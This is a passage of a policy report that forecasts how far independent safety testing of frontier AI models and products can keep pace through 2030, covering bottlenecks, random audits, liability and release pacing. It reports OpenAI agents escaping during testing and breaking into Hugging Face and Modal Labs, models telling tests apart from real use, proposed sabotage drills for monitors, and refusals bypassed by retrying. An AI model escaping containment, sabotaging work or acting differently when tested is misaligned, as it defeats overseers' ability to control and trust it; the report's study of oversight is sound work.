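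This record suggests that the central forecast is too optimistic about testing. Forecasters have underestimated gains most on tasks that software can score automatically, and those gains make tests longer and more expensive. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier plot showed, the computing needed for tests would grow 4.3- to 8-fold a year under AISI's token estimates, so 4.6-fold is near the bottom of the range. Naam's comparison suggests that AI will be slower to help with the messier parts of an evaluator's job. The record also gives no reason to expect institutions to hire faster, since Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

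### Probabilities for 2030

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 80% of the year's frontier models get some outside test, before or after release | 80% |
| At least half of them get a thorough evaluation by the standard above | 30% |
| Outsiders can rule out catastrophic risk from a typical frontier model more confidently than in 2026 | 30% |
| More than 1,000 people work as independent evaluators of advanced models | 45% |
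| Fewer than one in ten agents and products gets an outside test | 85% |

*The author's estimates.*

The first outcome needs only continued public funding and a modest test of each model. The main threat is that developers may keep their best models internal. The second would require most leading developers to grant inside access and someone to pay for very long tests. Over 100 researchers and others have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that welcomes frontier companies' calls for embedded evaluators. But the letter asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the companies. Those conditions would shrink the pool of eligible staff. Mowshowitz, for instance, thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like contract work. He also argues that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the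 employee-level access that Sam Altman promised.

The third outcome gets a low probability because METR's current reassurance about Anthropic's models is based mainly on their limited abilities. Evaluators would need much better evidence about intentions and safeguards to give the same reassurance without relying on those limits.

The estimate for products could be wrong if insurers or large customers start to demand tests, or if a cheap automated check comes to count as an outside test. Britain plans to support a recognised assurance profession, according to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, but qualifications alone won't make companies buy evaluations.

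### Which shortage stops growth first

The order of the bottlenecks differs between frontier models and ordinary products.

| Rank | Frontier models | Ordinary products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informative tests: already | Experts: already |
| 2 | Time and access: already, perhaps easing by 2028 | Time and access: about 2028 |
| 3 | Computing money: 2029 or 2030 | Informative tests: about 2029 |
| 4 | Experts: after 2030, unless releases speed up | Computing money: after 2030 |
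| 5 | Chips: after 2030 | Chips: after 2030 |

*The author's estimates. Each date assumes that evaluators have overcome the shortages ranked above it.*

For frontier models, informative tests run short first because models outgrow them quickly. Suppose a team spends five months building a test, as long as it took to build AISI's hardest range. The team aims at tasks twice as long as current models can manage. If horizons double every 4.7 months, models will catch up just before the test is ready. To get a year's use out of the test, the team must aim at tasks about 12 times as long as models can manage when work begins (2^(17 ÷ 4.7)). It is hard to find people who can complete tasks that long, or to check that the tasks are possible.

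Tests of models' intentions have a different weakness because models may recognize them. In a November research note from METR, AI investigators explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns that evaluation awareness reduces trust in some results, and says AI auditing is still immature.

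Access comes second. Lack of access already prevents many evaluations, but a developer can fix that within weeks by signing an agreement, whereas nobody knows how to produce good tests on demand. Money for computing comes third and probably becomes a limit in 2029 or 2030. Developers could postpone that by donating usage, and several already give METR free tokens. Experts come fourth because the number of frontier models is hardly growing, but few people can design hard tests, which is one reason informative tests come first. Chips come last because safety testing uses a tiny fraction of the world's supply.

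For ordinary products, the shortage of experts already prevents most testing, because an evaluator has to understand each product's tools, permissions and users. The cheapest level of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. At the midpoint, auditing 10,000 products would cost $4.5 billion, several times the revenue of Britain's assurance market. Few companies would pay that unless forced to, and the UK government thinks both supply and demand are below their potential. The lack of buyers is therefore one reason for the lack of experts.

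If AI did most of the experts' work, the next obstacle would probably be getting permission to test. An outsider can chat with a product through an ordinary account, but attacking it properly requires a safe copy of the systems it connects to. Tests should stay informative longer for products than for frontier models, because a check that an agent cannot delete a customer's files doesn't become obsolete when a model gets better at mathematics.

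### The case for putting access first

Many evaluators would say that access matters more than tests for frontier models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company could read training records and see what models do in real work. This evidence remains available as models improve, and it is less likely to be distorted by a model detecting a test. If it can replace artificial tests, the shortage of those tests matters much less.

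Resources can also partly replace one another, so the scarcest one does not always set the limit. To measure this, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and their access to the audited model's internal workings. More queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups, but access was decisive in catching a developer faking a model's answers. For detecting lies by large language models, access to a single internal layer brought most of the benefit.

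These experiments show that the best order of spending depends on the question. They provide less evidence about dangerous abilities, which Goyal and colleagues did not study, and using a larger auditing network differs from giving the model under test a larger token budget.

Developers' own experience is the better reason to expect a shortage of tests before a shortage of access. Anthropic's researchers have as much access to their models as anyone, yet they and METR remained quite uncertain how to interpret the evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The margin between the two shortages is small, though, and access would run short first at a developer that still gives outsiders only a few days with a finished model.

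### Indicators to watch

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and whether oversight is keeping up. Several would also work for safety testing, although the paper concerns work inside AI companies. To test oversight capacity, a company would tell an AI system to secretly sabotage experiments, then count how often the company's monitoring catches it. To track demand for oversight, companies would record real attempts by AI systems to subvert research and list the actions that AI may take without human approval. Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing how many faults remain in AI-written work after different amounts of human review, which comes closest to directly measuring the gap between oversight capacity and demand.

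These figures would be sensitive, and a rise in recorded incidents might only mean better detection. Five simpler indicators would show whether the forecast is going wrong:

- **The useful life of tests.** If new tests of dangerous abilities regularly remained hard for more than a year, informative tests would no longer deserve first place.
- **AI-designed evaluations.** METR's staff found none useful in 2026. If experts accepted even a quarter of them, the scenario in which automation multiplies output would become much more likely.
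- **Inside access.** The number to watch is how many leading developers let independent teams examine models during training, and for how many months.
- **Token budgets.** If models' scores were still rising when their tokens ran out, and evaluators could not afford more, computing money would have become a limit sooner than forecast.
- **Tests of prominent agents.** If a repeat of the 2025 survey found third-party tests for ten of 30 agents instead of three, the forecast for products would look too pessimistic.

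## What follows if testing stays behind

If the forecast is roughly right, evaluators in 2030 will test most frontier models in some way, but fewer than one in ten of the products that run on them. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm an untested system can do and whether anyone can fix it afterwards.

### Does a permanent backlog matter?

One view is that a lag in testing hardly matters, because most untested systems are low-risk copies of a few tested models. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the prominent agents rely on the same three model families. Evaluators could therefore concentrate on those. A chatbot that tells customers a shop's opening hours adds little to the risks of its underlying model. Attackers use only about 1.4% of published software flaws, which offers some support for this view.

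The opposing view is that this concentration lets one flaw affect many products. If 10,000 products were split evenly among three model families, a flaw in one family could reach about 3,300 of them. Staufer and colleagues also warn that shared models can become single points of failure, for instance when an update makes a model less safe.

A rough calculation shows where each view holds:

*value of a test = chance of a serious flaw × chance that the test finds it × harm avoided by finding it*

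Suppose 2% of systems have a serious flaw and a test finds 80% of those flaws. A six-week product test costs about $34,000 at the staff rates in the forecast, so it pays for itself only if finding a flaw prevents more than about $2.1 million of harm. Few simple products could do that much damage. A thorough evaluation of a shared model costs about $2.4 million, so at the same odds finding a flaw would have to prevent $150 million of harm. Spread across 3,300 products, that is only about $45,000 each. A testing backlog therefore looks tolerable for simple products but not for shared models. This conclusion depends on invented odds and on measuring harm in money, which is a poor measure of a catastrophe.

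Open-weight models are the hardest case. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model, but permanently loses those options after publishing the weights, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. A cyber range attempt with 100 million tokens cost an estimated $1.19 on V4-Pro, compared with about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5.

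The best open models in AISI's hacking tests performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Tests of closed models therefore give some warning of what anyone will soon be able to download, but an evaluator with a backlog of more than seven months would lose that warning. Open weights also have benefits. Users can keep their data private, no provider can change or retire the model they depend on, and a test result stays valid as long as nobody modifies the weights.

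### Triage and shared tests

Evaluators who can't test every system can start with those most likely to do serious harm. Suppose 200 of 10,000 systems are seriously flawed, and 150 of the flawed ones are among the 1,500 systems with the broadest permissions. If tests caught every flaw, testing 150 systems chosen at random from that group would find about 15 flawed ones, compared with about 3 if evaluators chose from all 10,000. But the 50 flawed systems outside the group would go untested.

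Triage also requires judging risk before testing, and the simplest measure is size. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed mandatory independent testing for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Quartz (2026) reported. The rule would cover only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. A government agency would review these company criteria at least once a year. Size is easy to check, but the rule would miss a dangerous model from a small company.

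Evaluators can instead choose which models to test by their likely ability. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its comparison because they were candidates to lead open models in hacking, and it tested only hacking. It would not have picked a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

Testers could also save work by testing each shared model thoroughly and only lightly checking the tools and permissions of the products that use it. This is reasonable when a company adds only instructions and tools, but much riskier when someone has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that harmfulness scores differed even between versions that shared the same data and settings except for the random seed (the starting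 point for chance choices in training). *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may also download fine-tuned models from public sites without repeating the original safety training.

Testing could keep up more easily if fine-tuned models could be checked with little work. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a check in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They compared 213 fine-tuned models with the originals on 1,523 safety prompts, then trained small add-ons that let a model describe how its own safety had changed. On new models and familiar types of harm, the method correctly chose between "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier" 73% of the time for one model family and 61% for another. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 65% and 54% of the time. On unfamiliar types of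 harm, the method barely beat that guess for one of the families. It is not yet accurate enough to replace a safety test of each fine-tuned model.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the light check. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot can't foresee every use of the agents its customers build with Breeze, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model. Each could easily assume the other had done the testing.

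### Random audits

A random audit shows how common a problem is without testing every system. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one bad item:

*chance = 1 − C(n − k, m) ÷ C(n, m)*

If 2% of 10,000 systems are seriously flawed and auditors test 150 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed system, assuming that a test always recognises a flaw. But on average they find only 3 of the 200. The other 197 stay in use, and each untested system still has a 2% chance of being seriously flawed.

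| Seriously flawed systems among 10,000 | Chance that 150 random tests find at least one | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.15 |
| 50 | 53% | 0.75 |
| 200 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 15 |

*Calculated from the formula, rounded.*

Audits can therefore estimate how many systems in a population are flawed, but they don't establish that each system is safe. With 150 tests, even that estimate is rough. If auditors found three flawed systems, the true total could plausibly be from about 40 to 570. If they found none, it could still be as high as 200.

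An average can also hide a dangerous minority of cases. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the example of a system that fails in 15% of cases within a small subgroup and 2% of all others. If the subgroup makes up 1% of cases, an audit of 400 cases passes the system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 almost always passes it, even though the subgroup's failure rate is three times the limit. Auditors would have to sample 31,200 cases to give the subgroup its own guarantee.

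Evaluators would have time for some random audits. At six staff-weeks each, 150 tests would take 900 staff-weeks, about 14% of the testing time of the 300 evaluators assumed in the forecast for 2026. But to find half of the 200 flawed systems at random, auditors would have to test half of all systems, which would take over four times as long as those evaluators have. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends choosing some audits at random and others for signs of risk. That mixture suits AI products too, because the random audits can show whether selection by signs of risk is missing flawed systems.

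Audits could also deter carelessness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a simple rule, in which a company complies if

*cost of complying < chance of detection × (penalty + other losses)*

If auditors check 150 of 10,000 products with tests that catch 80% of flaws, a flawed product has a 1.2% chance of detection. If avoiding the flaw costs $34,000, the penalty and other losses must exceed $2.8 million to make compliance worthwhile. The paper favours better detection and targeting over more auditors. Targeting could help more here, because even a perfect test would raise the chance of detection only to 1.5%.

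The main practical obstacle is that nobody has a complete list of AI products to sample from. Auditors who use a public directory will miss companies' internal agents and privately modified models.

### Monitoring after release

Regulators and companies can also watch for harm once a system is in use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites finance, health care and medicines, where monitoring continues throughout a product's life. For AI, developers would keep records of what their systems do, report serious incidents, and repair or withdraw a system when something goes wrong. Anthropic's June framework would give developers 15 days to report serious security incidents, according to The Decoder.

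Monitoring works best for popular products and frequent, limited harms. Suppose a flaw causes harm once in 100,000 uses. A product with ten million uses a day would produce 100 cases a day, enough for its developer to notice quickly. Even so, about 1,500 people could be harmed before a 15-day deadline. A product with 1,000 uses a day would produce one case every 100 days, and its developer might never see the pattern.

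Many agents are not ready for this kind of oversight. In the 2025 survey, Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of 30 agents either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. Four had no documented way to stop them. Six identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers, so a website's owner might not realise that an AI agent had caused a problem. More encouragingly, 18 agents had a programme for outsiders to report security flaws.

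Nobody can monitor or switch off private copies of open-weight models. Monitoring also comes too late for any harm that is intolerable even once, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

### Liability and insurance

Liability gives developers a financial reason to test without requiring the government to do the testing. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, prefers product liability and market pressure to an approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). From 9 December 2026, the EU will apply strict liability to standalone software, so a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if the maker wasn't careless.

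Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants liability based on fault, alongside regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that obeying AI laws should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone can't ensure safety. The case for adding regulation is strongest for very large harms. A company worth $10 million that causes $1 billion of damage can pay only about 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Victims also need evidence of what the system did, which they may not have if nobody kept records.

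Insurance could help with both problems, since an insurer can pay more than a small company and can demand tests before it offers cover. But insurers rely on most customers not making claims at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 AI products, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year and, if the claims are independent, will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the products share one flawed model, the insurer could owe $1 billion at once. Insurers might therefore exclude the shared flaws that matter most from their policies, or refuse to cover products whose models lack a thorough evaluation. A refusal would give companies a strong reason to pay for tests.

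### Testing during training

All these remedies assume that the danger begins at release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, disagrees. In a post on X quoted by Axios, he wrote that a smart, misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they escaped in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

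Evaluators who test a model during training have more time to investigate and can find a problem before the developer relies on the model. They need access to unfinished models, secure places to run them, and someone with the authority to stop training. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November for independent monitors inside AI companies and for emergency shutdowns.

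Earlier testing also takes more work. Testing 15 frontier models at five points in training would require 75 evaluations. The 300 evaluators in the forecast could spend about 88 staff-weeks on each, compared with 440 if they tested each model only once, when it was finished. A result from halfway through training may no longer hold at the end. Since the July escape happened during a test, more tests of unfinished models would also create more opportunities for an escape unless containment improved.

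### Slower releases

Developers could reduce the backlog by releasing fewer systems or leaving more time between releases. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day, the number had passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted a way to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown.

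Amodei, who signed the letter, went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. Under the plan, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei opposes a complete pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology's benefits are too great to give up.

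The wait would be two to three times the 20 business days (four weeks) in the EU's code of practice, giving evaluators more time than they usually get. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of 14 days, though it may lengthen this. That is half the EU's minimum for testing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks developers need to stop.

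Neither wait would necessarily reduce the number of systems that need testing, because a company could still sell a model while keeping it out of its own research. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every six months. Adding 75 days to each generation would cut its output from two generations a year to about 1.4, and adding 14 days would cut it to about 1.9. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. In the earlier invented example, a single six-week delay would only postpone the fall in coverage by six weeks. Slowing the growth of demand to 45% a year, the same rate as capacity, would stop the fall.

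Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while the "long tail of small custom models" cannot. The arithmetic supports this if the same rules apply to everyone, since a $2.4 million evaluation would cost a company earning $500 million 0.5% of its revenue, but a company earning $10 million 24%. Anthropic's June framework largely avoids the problem by exempting smaller companies. But the exemption leaves a gap in testing, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards. Publicly funded light tests would narrow the gap without adding to startups' costs.

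A company that writes the rules might also choose a friendly tester. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's framework would guard against this with a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers. This safeguard matters more to Sacks's charge than Amodei's motives do, because a rule can be useful even if its author gains from it.

Delaying model releases can also cause serious harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a disease kills a million people a year, delaying its cure by six weeks would lead to about 115,000 more deaths. A six-week delay to a model release would have that effect only if it delayed the cure by the full six weeks, and many other steps, such as clinical trials, also take time. A blanket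 delay could also hold back security fixes and safer replacements for models already in use.

Delay also sets companies back. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company used the time partly to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. But few companies will accept such delays for long if their competitors don't. The case for waiting is strongest before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, because a mistake there is permanent and a few weeks' delay sets the developer back no more than it would elsewhere.

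### How untested systems come to seem safe

If most products never get a safety test, buyers will look for other reassurance. A company may adopt an agent because its competitors use it and nothing bad has happened to them. The next buyer then sees one more satisfied customer, even though nobody has tested the agent for safety.

A year without incidents is weak evidence that a product is safe. Suppose 2% of products have a serious flaw, and a flawed product has a 30% chance of causing a visible incident in its first year. After a year without one, the chance that a product is flawed falls only to 1.4%. Passing a test that catches 80% of flaws would lower it from 2% to 0.4%.

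A customer who sees that an AI agent has a compliance certificate may reasonably assume that someone has tested how the agent behaves, but many compliance standards concern data security and company procedures instead. Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards for 25 of the 30 agents, although most of the 30 had no published safety results.

A public label could correct this by showing who tested a system, which version they tested, when and for what. It would need separate entries for "no test", "no public information" and "changed since the last test", because these mean different things to a buyer. Hospitals and banks could then refuse untested agents for sensitive work, and insurers could charge more to cover them. A compulsory register of labels would also give auditors the list of systems they now lack for choosing which to check at random.

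Labels could cause harm if buyers read "tested" as "safe", or if attackers used the register to pick untested targets. They would also go out of date quickly unless developers had to report changes. A short description would therefore be better than a single pass mark. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the hacking entry might read: "Tested by AISI, 10 to 13 November 2026, with safeguards off, on one small network without defenders. Results do not apply to the public version."
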